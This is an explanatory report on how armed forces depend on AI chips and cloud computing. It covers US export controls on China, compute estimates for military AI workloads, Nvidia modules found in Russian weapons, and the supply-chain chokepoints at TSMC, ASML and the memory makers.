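# Chips, cloud computing and military AI: dependence as a strategic vulnerability, and the role of export controls

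## Why chips and cloud services matter to armed forces

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, find targets, steer drones, plan operations and write software. The more demanding of these tasks need specialised chips that very few firms can design or manufacture, and a growing share of the work runs in data centres owned by commercial cloud companies. Armed forces that rely on AI therefore depend on outside suppliers, often in other countries. The United States has used this dependence against China by restricting sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers of every kind since October 2022, partly to hold back the Chinese armed forces. American forces also depend on chip factories in Taiwan and on computing from a few private firms.

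### Chips, data centres and cloud services

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a piece of semiconductor material, usually silicon. The processor in an office computer handles many kinds of task, whereas an AI chip specialises in carrying out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time, because modern AI models consist mostly of such calculations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University uses the term "AI chip" for chips that are faster and more efficient at AI calculations but are less suited to other kinds. The most common type is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed for drawing images. The American firm Nvidia dominates the GPU market. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is even more specialised. Hanna Dohmen of CSET told the Associated Press that there is no fully agreed definition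 of an AI chip. This matters in law because an official who wants to restrict AI chips has to specify which ones count.

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of chips. Manufacturers assemble chips into devices called accelerators, fit those into servers and stack the servers in racks. A data centre houses many such racks, with the power, cooling and cabling to run them. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of a newer type. A machine that OpenAI was then planning with Oracle was to have 400,000 chips of a still newer type. The guide also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in computing power for training came from adding more chips, and the rest from better chips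 and longer training runs. A country with inferior chips can therefore make up some of the difference by using more of them, if it can get enough.

AI uses computing power, or "compute", in two ways. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using a large amount of data. Inference runs the finished model to get answers. Training is one large job, while inference is a small job that recurs with every question. Amazon, which rents out machines for both, stresses speed and cost per query for inference. A military can train a model at home, years before a war, but inference has to happen when the force needs the answer, either in a distant data centre reached by a communications link or on the drone or vehicle itself (edge computing). An embargo that began on the first day of a war would leave existing models and chips working, but it would stop the force from adding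 to them or replacing what it lost.

Cloud providers rent out processors, storage and ready-made software, which customers use over a network. The provider owns the machines and keeps them in its own buildings. Some chips can only be rented; Google, according to IAPS, does not sell its TPUs to outsiders. Renting gives an armed force quick access to machines it could not afford or build in time, but the provider controls and maintains the equipment and can cut off access.

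### When dependence becomes a vulnerability

Armed forces buy thousands of things, from boots to satellite launches, and most of these dependencies are harmless. A dependence is a strategic vulnerability when the force relies heavily on the item, few suppliers provide it, replacing it would take a long time, and an opponent or the supplier itself can exploit the dependence. A dependence that meets only one of these conditions is a nuisance.

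In *How to Fight an Economic War*, Edward Fishman (2026) of the Council on Foreign Relations sets similar tests for a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that one of them, or its government, can halt the rest of the chain. One country or a group of close allies must hold a near-monopoly, the target must have no short-term substitute, and using the chokepoint must hurt the target badly while doing little harm to the country using it. His examples include alarming dependences that fail these tests. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, the shelves emptied. Within a year, however, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. A typical rare-earth mine, by contrast, takes nine years to reach production. Canada sends more than 75% of its exports to the United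 States, but tariffs on Canadian goods also hurt American households and car makers, and Washington soon exempted most of those goods.

The AI chip market is highly concentrated. Fishman puts Nvidia's share at more than 85%, and IAPS gives a range of 80 to 95%, excluding the TPUs that Google keeps for its own use. Cloud computing is less concentrated, though Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle together hold over 70% of the world market by Fishman's figures. These shares don't establish how much an armed force depends on either product, because they cover all sales, most of which are civilian, and some weapons don't need the latest chips. A missile guided by an old, cheap processor, for example, is unaffected by who makes the newest one.

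There are four ways to exploit a dependence, and the simplest is to refuse supply. In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to any company in the world that used American technology to make chips for the Chinese firm Huawei.

An enemy can also destroy the supply. During the war that began in February 2026, Iran disrupted the Strait of Hormuz by striking a small number of ships with cheap drones and missiles, which led other tankers to avoid the strait. Attacks on data centres in the Gulf exposed cloud computing to the same danger.

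Spying or tampering is harder to document, because success leaves no trace that the victim can see, but suspicion alone has effects. After Washington approved the sale of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, Beijing raised security concerns about it. The US Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) treats these concerns with some scepticism, as possibly a way to obtain technical disclosures and better chips. That may well be right, but a buyer who cannot fully inspect a chip still has to trust the seller.

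Finally, a supplier can keep supplying but attach conditions. AI companies publish usage policies that forbid some applications of their models, and these can bind military customers too. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, ordered its buyers to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to choose models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

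Different threats need different defences. A government can stockpile chips against an embargo, but the stockpile doesn't help if someone has tampered with the chips. Stockpiling isn't possible for cloud services, because access ends when the provider closes the account or a missile hits the data centre.

### Weaponized interdependence

The idea that trade can be a weapon is old. Farrell and Newman (2019) added an account of where in the world economy that weapon lies, and their article introduced the term "weaponized interdependence" to the study of international relations. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, summarizes the concept as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others in it.

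Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman use network theory to argue that a few hubs form in global networks and most other participants come to depend on them. They were responding to the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had held that global networks have many centres, that dependence in them tends to be mutual, and that the remaining imbalances would shrink as others filled the gaps. A network consists of nodes (banks, firms, computers) and the ties between them. As it grows, newcomers prefer to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because a service with more users is worth more to each of them and because those running the busiest nodes learn the most. Businesses looking for efficiency build the hubs without anyone having to plan them, and governments later find that they can use them.

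Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international payments. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, largely because they feared becoming dependent on a rival system owned by a single New York bank. In 1977 it served roughly 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank that lost access had almost no alternative.

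A state that controls such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. The United States and its allies had both in the case of SWIFT, so long as they agreed among themselves. With the internet, Washington could oblige American companies to hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut another country off.

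Farrell and Newman did not test their argument on chips. Their two cases are payments and the internet, and global supply chains appear in a footnote, as anecdotal evidence, with a news story about Huawei. The argument fits chips well on authority and institutions, because the United States has an agency with the legal power to stop shipments, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Some of the hubs are abroad, so Washington negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands over chipmaking machines and wrote rules that reach foreign factories using American technology. The argument fits less well on what keeps a hub in place. SWIFT keeps its position because everyone else uses it, so a challenger has to persuade thousands of banks to move together. Chip factories depend instead on skill, machinery and money, which a determined rival with a large home market can work on alone,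 even if it takes many years.

Farrell and Newman claim only that hubs resist change in the short to medium term, and Fishman thinks a chokepoint weakens each time a government uses it. US financial sanctions on Russia in 2014 prompted China to launch its own payment system in 2015. That system now has around 1,700 participating institutions but is still much smaller than SWIFT. Fishman sees it as insurance, because Beijing could expand it quickly if it lost access to the dollar. Keohane and Nye's prediction could still come true for chips, and export controls could make that happen sooner.

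### What the American and Chinese armed forces want from AI

In the January 2026 strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" American force and ordered seven lead projects to build it. One develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to help manage battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Hegseth also wants the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and more computing power "from datacenters to the edge". To get that computing power, the Department of War plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing. These orders and intentions do not prove what works in the field,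 but they do make the pace of American military AI depend on the progress and goodwill of a few suppliers.

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that Chinese leaders describe the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as a passage from mechanization (machines and equipment) through informatization (networks and data) to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other emerging technologies. The PLA expects AI to speed up decisions and make strikes more precise. It also wants AI to compensate for what it sees as weaknesses in its own officer corps, a motive that American planners do not publicly state for themselves. At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for wider military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and the gradual building of an "intelligent military system", according to the state news agency Xinhua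 (*Xi Focus*, 2026). He also pressed the PLA to meet its goals for 2027, the centenary of its founding.

Officially, the PLA still wants human commanders in charge. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted keywords in the PLA's daily newspaper since 2018. Articles touching on AI rose from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025, and those that state that a human commander has the final say rose faster, from 45 to 153. The newspaper prints only what the leadership authorises, so the figures track the official line and don't show what officers think or what the software does.

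The state-owned arms conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology this requires, and the PLA increasingly turns to commercial companies under a policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian firms and research into military work. The Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted in DefenseScoop (2025), describes the policy as a way for the PLA to bring private-sector AI breakthroughs into military systems. The report lists coding for cyber operations, answering questions for decision-makers and tailoring propaganda among the military uses of language models. Most of these tasks resemble civilian ones and run on the same chips.

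### From named buyers to a class of chips

Military-civil fusion made Washington's existing export controls less effective. Before 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS waived licence requirements for sales of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to Chinese military firms if the stated use was non-military. The first Trump administration tightened this by targeting particular buyers, mainly through the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. These restrictions applied only to the organisations named. In November 2020 Huawei, which was already on the list, sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved some of its research teams and advanced technology there. BIS did not list Honor, which resumed dealing with American suppliers. The list could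 also do little about a civilian company that bought chips lawfully and then worked for the PLA. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted advanced AI chips by their technical performance for all buyers in China. The rule therefore also affected Chinese companies with no military business. BIS kept the Entity List as well, and added another 140 Chinese organisations to it in 2024.

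## How much computing power military AI needs

Restricting chips by their performance hurts the PLA only if its AI needs high performance. Some of its AI does, but some would run on a module that costs a few hundred dollars. The computing power needed depends largely on whether the computing happens on the weapon, at a headquarters or in the cloud data centre that serves it, or in the cluster of machines where engineers train the model.

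### Weapons, headquarters and training clusters

On a drone or missile, AI mostly recognises targets and steers. An enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs, but a drone that can finish the flight alone doesn't depend on one. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. Onboard software now locks on to targets at an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 metres. These tasks need a computer that is light, draws little power and is cheap enough to lose with the weapon. A typical choice is the Jetson Orin, a module smaller than a bank card, which Nvidia sells for robots and smart cameras.

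Headquarters use AI to combine reports from many sensors, summarise documents, suggest plans and targets, and attack or defend computer networks. The American Maven Smart System and Ukraine's Delta do this kind of work. Sam Bresnick of CSET argues in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) that merging sensor feeds, running language models and supporting decisions all require advanced chips, while computer vision often does not. The hardware is usually built up from servers that each hold eight data-centre accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100. A small headquarters might own one of these servers, and a large command might rent hundreds.

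In a training cluster, a fast network links thousands of these accelerators so that they can work on one job for weeks or months.

A weapon with a cheap chip still depends on computers elsewhere to retrain its target-recognition model. CSIS warns that these models lose accuracy as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, unless engineers keep updating them with fresh battlefield data. But vision models are small, and retraining one takes far less computing power than training a language model.

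### Two rules for estimating compute

Two formulas estimate how much calculation a language model needs. In these formulas, N is the number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data.

- Inference: about 2 × N operations for each token
- Training: about 6 × N × D operations in total

To process a token, the model multiplies incoming numbers by its parameters and adds up the results, which takes two operations per parameter. Training starts with this same forward pass. The software then compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much calculation, adding four operations per parameter for a total of six. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) derived the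 training formula this way. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses both formulas as the standard approximation, and the training formula still appears in a current textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The formulas apply to transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Their most important omission is the work of relating each token to the text before it, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* estimates that this work stays a fairly small part of the total while the text is shorter than about twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). A 70-billion-parameter model typically has a width of about 8,000, so the formulas hold for texts of up to roughly 100,000 tokens and give estimates that are too low for much longer ones. Many newer models use only some of their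 parameters for each token, so they need less calculation than their full size suggests, but the chips still have to hold every parameter in memory.

### Using and training a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a headquarters wants a model with 70 billion parameters to read 10 million tokens an hour, or about 7.5 million English words of intercepted messages, reports and news. Each token takes 140 billion operations, so the model needs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, or about 390 trillion a second. Nvidia rates the H100 at nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second for 16-bit calculations, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30% utilisation, an H100 does about 300 trillion useful operations a second, so the job needs 1.3 H100s, which in practice means two.

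Holding the model in memory also takes two H100 chips, because its 70 billion parameters fill 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and one H100 has 80 gigabytes. Engineers can fit the model on one chip by compressing the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate.

A model writes more slowly than it reads, because it can read many tokens of a document at once but writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips must fetch all the parameters from memory again. Two H100s can together fetch about 6.7 terabytes a second, enough for 48 passes through the model's 140 gigabytes of parameters. One user can therefore get at most 48 tokens a second, or about 170,000 an hour, however fast the processors calculate. Answering many users at once raises the total, because each pass through the parameters can then produce a token for every user. With about 60 simultaneous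 conversations, the two chips could in theory produce 10 million tokens an hour. But each conversation also takes up memory, and the model leaves only 20 gigabytes free, so a busy headquarters would want four chips or a compressed model.

To train such a model itself on 15 trillion tokens, the force would need 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 6.3 × 10²⁴, according to the formula. If the H100s run at 40% of their rated speed, which is realistic for a well-managed training run, the job takes about 4.4 million H100-hours. A thousand chips would take half a year, and 16 chips about 31 years.

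The force could save time by using less data. Earlier research on a model called Chinchilla found that training on about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, and later checks moved the figure closer to 25, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would need only 1.4 trillion tokens. Developers often use far more because a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and is cheaper to run. When many people will use the model, those savings outweigh the cost of the extra training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* calculates this trade-off.

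The table compares these jobs with the much smaller one of adapting a finished model to military language by training it further on a billion tokens of the force's documents. It uses the same assumed utilisation rates, 30% for reading and 40% for training.

| Job with a 70-billion-parameter model | Operations | On 16 H100s | On 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 10 million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
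| Adapting it with 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 18 hours | 18 minutes |
| Training on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ | 3 years | 17 days |
| Training on 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 31 years | 6 months |

These estimates cover a single successful training run. They exclude failed attempts, experiments and time lost when chips break, all of which add to the cost.

A force that can download a finished open-weight model needs only a few chips to run it, and two servers are enough to adapt it. Training a comparable model takes about a thousand chips running for months, or more chips if the force needs it sooner. The gap widens with model size, because a model ten times as large needs ten times as many operations per token to run but a hundred times as many operations in total to train, if developers train both models on 20 tokens per parameter.

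A chip embargo can do little to stop an armed force from using a model that someone else has already published, but it can slow the training of later models, including those of civilian companies that the force might adopt. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trains its models on American chips, and Bresnick found its name repeatedly in PLA purchasing documents. A force that relies on such companies avoids the cost of training but depends on them to keep publishing, and its opponents can download the same models.

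### Why a few chips may not be enough

Two H100s are enough for one modest task, but demand rises quickly when a whole force uses AI. Armed forces rarely publish how many tokens they use. If each of the US Department of War's three million staff used 10,000 tokens a day, about the length of a long report, the total would be 30 billion a day. Processing them within an eight-hour working day with the same 70-billion-parameter model would take about 500 H100s.

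Reasoning models need more computing power because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. If these steps multiplied the number of tokens by ten, the same staff would need about 5,000 H100s, and probably more, since the model writes the extra tokens and writing takes more GPU time than reading. Developers used to focus on the cost of training. As *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* describes, wider use and longer reasoning have made inference a large cost too, and have changed how developers decide how big a model should be.

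AI agents can use even more computing power per person. An agent might take 100 steps an hour and reread 100,000 tokens of orders, messages and earlier results at each step. It would then process 10 million tokens an hour, as much as the whole headquarters in the example above, and a thousand such agents would occupy about 1,300 H100s. Software can store the results of earlier reading and avoid most of this repetition, so the number of chips needed depends heavily on how well engineers design the system.

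Simulation also adds to demand. One of the PLA purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues examined was for software to train decision-making programs inside simulations. If 100 simulated commanders each process a million tokens in a war game, one game takes little computing power, but playing it 10,000 times to compare plans takes a trillion tokens. Processing that many would take 16 H100s eleven months, which may be too long for a staff planning a campaign, or 1,000 H100s five and a half days.

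All these figures rest on invented workloads and could be several times too high or too low. They still suggest that limits on chips affect how widely and quickly a force can use AI, even when the limits cannot stop it from using AI. Bresnick similarly thinks a shortage of advanced hardware may constrain the PLA's ambition to spread AI across the force, but he doesn't expect stricter controls to endanger all its military AI.

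### Cheap chips in Russian weapons

One objection to restricting advanced chips is that weapons don't use them. Russia is the best test of this because the United States, the European Union, Japan and others cut off its supply of military electronics after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukrainian investigators have been taking Russian weapons apart since.

Investigators have repeatedly found Nvidia's small Jetson computing modules in Russian weapons. The Institute for Science and International Security described one in the Lancet-3 attack drone, where it helps the drone find and follow objects. Ukrainian military intelligence later found Jetsons in an upgraded Geran-2, the Russian copy of Iran's Shahed drone (Litnarovych, *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*), and in the V2U, a drone that uses image recognition to choose targets (DroneXL, 2025).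 The V2U's module costs $249 and sits inside a Chinese minicomputer (iHLS, *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*). In August 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found another Jetson in the new S-71 Monochrome cruise missile (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *War&Sanctions*, 2026).

A module found in the wreckage does not prove that the weapon used AI. Ukrainian intelligence wrote only that the Monochrome's Jetson "may indicate" it. There is more evidence of AI use in a drone that exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation cited by The Insider, operators sent the drone towards the station, and specialists who examined the wreckage concluded that it chose its own target in the last part of the flight. The software had reportedly learned to recognise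 propane tanks. A cheap chip was enough to choose the target, but the drone failed to get round a building in its way and blew up before it reached the tanks.

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022, a year before the Jetson model in the Monochrome came out. Nvidia's explanation is that many resellers offer used modules, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*. Customs records point to a larger trade. In *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026), Mitch Jackson, an American lawyer, cites a Reuters report that $17.6 million of Nvidia goods of all kinds entered Russia through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023.

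The objection is therefore largely right about individual weapons. Russia has put AI on drones, and at least the hardware for AI on a cruise missile, using modules that Nvidia sells to students and hobbyists. Most of the foreign electronics in its weapons are simpler than these modules. By Jackson's count, Ukraine's public database held 6,377 records of foreign components in November 2026, and only nine listed Nvidia as the maker. These records cover types of parts and do not show how many weapons carried each one.

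### Price, delay and quality

Cheap chips can still be hard to replace, and Russia has suffered from its dependence on them. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) Institute tracks Russian imports of 50 types of goods that the sanctioning countries consider critical to the war, from integrated circuits to bearings and machine tools. The total value of these imports fell by more than half and has not returned to its pre-war level, although Russia's arms factories need more of these goods than before. China's share of the imports rose from 25–30% to at least 75%.

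China has not filled the gap in Russia's imports of integrated circuits. Before the war, Russia bought these mainly from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. The figure reached $63 million that December, apparently because Russia was trying to build a stockpile. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) write that Hong Kong, now the largest supplier, hardly makes up for even the lost Dutch deliveries and probably re-exports some Western chips at a markup. Russia no longer publishes detailed customs data, so KSE relies on what other countries report selling to Russia. Those reports miss some of the trade, so the real fall in imports is probably smaller than the recorded one.

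Estimates of the extra cost differ widely. In 2025, Russia paid Chinese sellers a premium of about 300% for the goods on the list, or four times what China's other customers paid. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) instead compares what Russia paid all its suppliers with the world market price, and finds a premium below 50% for most of the war. Besides using different benchmarks, the estimates depend heavily on how analysts treat extreme prices and combine unlike goods. Russia also paid China a premium before the invasion, perhaps because it bought better versions of the same goods. A Bank of Finland study avoids part of this problem by measuring changes over time. It found that Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, against 9% for other countries (The Moscow Times, 2025). CEPII's *Working Around Sanctions.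 What Cost to Russia?* (2025) attributes the general rise in Russian import prices mainly to sellers taking larger profits. This evidence suggests that Russia pays substantially more for Chinese goods because of the war, though nobody has established how much more overall.

Russian court records show the delays and poor quality in more detail. In cases collected in The Insider's *Frozen accounts, fake parts, failed deliveries*, an arms maker rejected a shipment of programmable chips because scratches suggested they were second-hand. Another supplier delivered Chinese chips instead of American ones, and the buyer could not use them without changes to the Defence Ministry's reference software. A sonar manufacturer that could not get foreign parts held up the construction of two corvettes. A British company grew suspicious and stopped the delivery of a specialised communications module after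 receiving more than ten conflicting requests for it within a month. Deals that go smoothly don't end up in court, so these cases show what kinds of trouble occur but not how often.

Mathieu Boulègue of the London think tank Chatham House finds that Russia's arms industry has fitted less advanced electronics, making its weapons cheaper and more numerous but less reliable, with more misfires and accidents. They are still "good enough" to continue the war, which Russia fights largely with mass and attrition (Boulègue (2025), in *Russia’s struggle to modernize its military industry*). RUSI (2024), another London think tank, considers it unrealistic to expect sanctions to keep Russian weapons from the front. It proposes judging controls by whether they make weapons less reliable, scarcer or more expensive. By that standard, controls have had some success, even with ordinary chips.

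Low-end chips are difficult to control because the world makes and trades so many of them. Before the war, Russia took a nearly negligible share of the sanctioning countries' exports of the goods on KSE's list. Exports of these goods to China are so large that Risinger and colleagues think re-exports to Russia are impossible to detect in the trade totals. Jetsons are also easy to collect a few at a time, since each drone needs only one and works without the others.

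None of this applies directly to large clusters. Training a large language model requires thousands of far more expensive accelerators, connected in one place and supplied with power and spare parts for months. A missing or faulty batch can delay the whole training run, whereas a faulty Jetson affects only one drone. That should make a cluster easier to obstruct, but the Russian evidence cannot confirm it, because investigators have examined the computers inside the weapons, not those used to train the software.

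## The supply chain for advanced chips and its chokepoints

The accelerators in a training cluster depend on one of the longest supply chains in industry. For a chip such as Nvidia's H100, engineers in California design the circuits with American software. A factory in Taiwan makes the silicon on Dutch, Japanese and American machines and joins it to memory from South Korea, and another manufacturer builds the finished part into a server. Production stops if any of these steps stops, but some steps would be far easier to replace than others.

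### Designing the chip

The H100 has 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out a chip's calculations. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers describe in a programming language what each part of the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then turns the description into circuits, places every transistor, routes the wires and simulates the result. The simulation has to match the factory's process closely, because fixing a mistake after manufacture takes months.

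Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA hold roughly three-quarters of the market for chip design software. The first two are American, and Siemens EDA, though German-owned, grew out of an American firm. A newcomer would have to recreate decades of work on algorithms and persuade leading chip manufacturers to share confidential data about their processes. Even a Chinese military university has relied on American design software. According to the Congressional Research Service, Cadence pleaded guilty in July 2025 in a case over sales between 2015 and 2021 to the National University of Defense Technology, which supports China's supercomputing programmes.

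Chip design is more open to newcomers, despite Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the AI chip market. Google and Amazon entered from other businesses and now design accelerators for their own data centres. A new design takes two or three years, and the designer then has to find a manufacturer. According to *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026), by the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, Nvidia noticed the coming shortages early and reserved factory capacity, memory and materials. Google was slower to secure some components, and the shortages held back its products.

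### Making the silicon

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. It builds the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, coat it with light-sensitive resist, project the circuit pattern onto the resist, wash away the exposed parts and etch the film underneath. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times. Epoch AI estimates that the foundry makes the silicon roughly 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships.

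Defects limit how many usable chips a wafer yields. The H100's die, the rectangle of silicon that holds its circuits, measures 814 square millimetres, and about 60 fit on a wafer. In the simplest model, the share of dies without a defect is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 44% of the dies would be flawless, or about 27 per wafer. At 0.2, the share would fall to 20%, or about 12 per wafer. Nvidia reduces the loss by selling some dies with their faulty parts switched off, but a foundry with twice the defects still needs many more wafers to make the same number of chips. Reducing defects takes long experience of high-volume production, which is hard for a newcomer with few customers to gain.

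The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) took 72.5% of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. These figures cover both old and new manufacturing processes. For the advanced processes that AI chips need, Epoch AI puts TSMC's share at about 90%. IDC (2026) forecasts only 44% for TSMC in 2026 because its broader definition of the industry includes companies that make their own chips.

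TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it takes five to seven years to develop a new process, build the factories and reach high volume, though he has an obvious interest in discouraging rivals. Customers also can't switch foundries quickly, because they have to learn the new foundry's process and try it out on test chips. TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity and equipment in 2026 alone.

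Technical skill is only part of the barrier to competing with TSMC. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) notes that Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market before TSMC. (Names like "2-nanometre" identify a generation of chip technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.) But both companies still trail TSMC in making 3-nanometre chips for outside customers, and most designers choose a manufacturing process one to three years before production.

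### Why one company makes EUV machines

The finest layers of these chips need lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. The narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the process; it cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines and in practice stays near 0.3. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. The best of them hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises the aperture to 1.35 and lets them print lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so they can print lines about 12 nanometres wide even with a smaller aperture of 0.33.

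EUV light is very hard to produce and control. Inside the machine, a nozzle shoots out about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. A laser hits each droplet twice, first to flatten it and then to turn it into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the light has to travel through a vacuum, and the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon but still reflects only about 70% of the light. After ten mirrors, about 3% is left (0.7¹⁰), which is why the source has to be so powerful. Two German companies supply the hardest parts. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf makes the laser.

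ASML began researching EUV in the 1990s and took about two decades to reach mass production. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, gave up, and in 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped pay for ASML's research. Each machine costs over $100 million and only a handful of companies have bought any, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). A second supplier would have to repeat the development, find optics as good as those from Zeiss and then compete for the same few customers. China was due to receive its first machine in 2019, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, blocked the sale. According to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a Chinese laboratory has since reportedly built a prototype with parts from old ASML machines.

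### Finer patterns with older machines

A factory without EUV can get below the 43-nanometre limit by exposing the same layer several times. In the simplest method, it prints every second line and etches it, then shifts the pattern by half the spacing and prints the lines in between. Each exposure stays within the machine's limit, but the finished lines are twice as dense. The two sets have to line up to within a few nanometres, or neighbouring wires may touch.

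Another method needs less exact alignment. The factory prints one set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. The film on both sides remains, so each line becomes two, and repeating the process makes four. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines alone, and China's most advanced factories now do the same.

Manufacturing cost rises quickly with each pass. A layer that needs three exposures occupies the lithography machine three times as long as a layer that needs one. Every pass also adds deposition, etching and cleaning steps, each of which can go wrong. If 30 extra steps each ruined 1% of the chips, the factory would lose 26% of its output. An armed force that needs a few hundred accelerators can tolerate this, but the lost output and machine time would seriously limit a country that wants hundreds of thousands.

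Repeated exposure also makes a factory more dependent on its other tools. Applied Materials and Lam Research, both American, and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching. KLA, also American, has more than half the market for machines that inspect wafers, and Tokyo Electron has about 90% of the market for machines that apply and develop the resist. Factories fine-tune their processes around particular machines and hesitate to switch, which protects these firms, but they are still easier to replace than ASML. Chinese toolmakers already supply 40% of their home market for etching and thin-film deposition, though CSIS thinks their recent gains are probably in equipment for older processes.

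### Memory and packaging limit output

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) cuts the time that processors spend waiting for data. Manufacturers stack thin memory chips, connect them through thousands of tiny vertical wires and place the stack beside the processor. One bad layer can spoil a whole stack. If a manufacturer adds 12 layers and succeeds with each 99% of the time, only about 89% of its stacks work.

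Three companies share the HBM market. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix held 50%, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (Counterpoint Research, 2026). Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so an established memory maker can gain share quickly. A newcomer has to master ordinary memory, then learn to stack it, and then pass months of testing by each accelerator maker. China's CXMT has reached 10% of the market for DRAM, the memory used in HBM stacks, but doesn't appear in the HBM figures.

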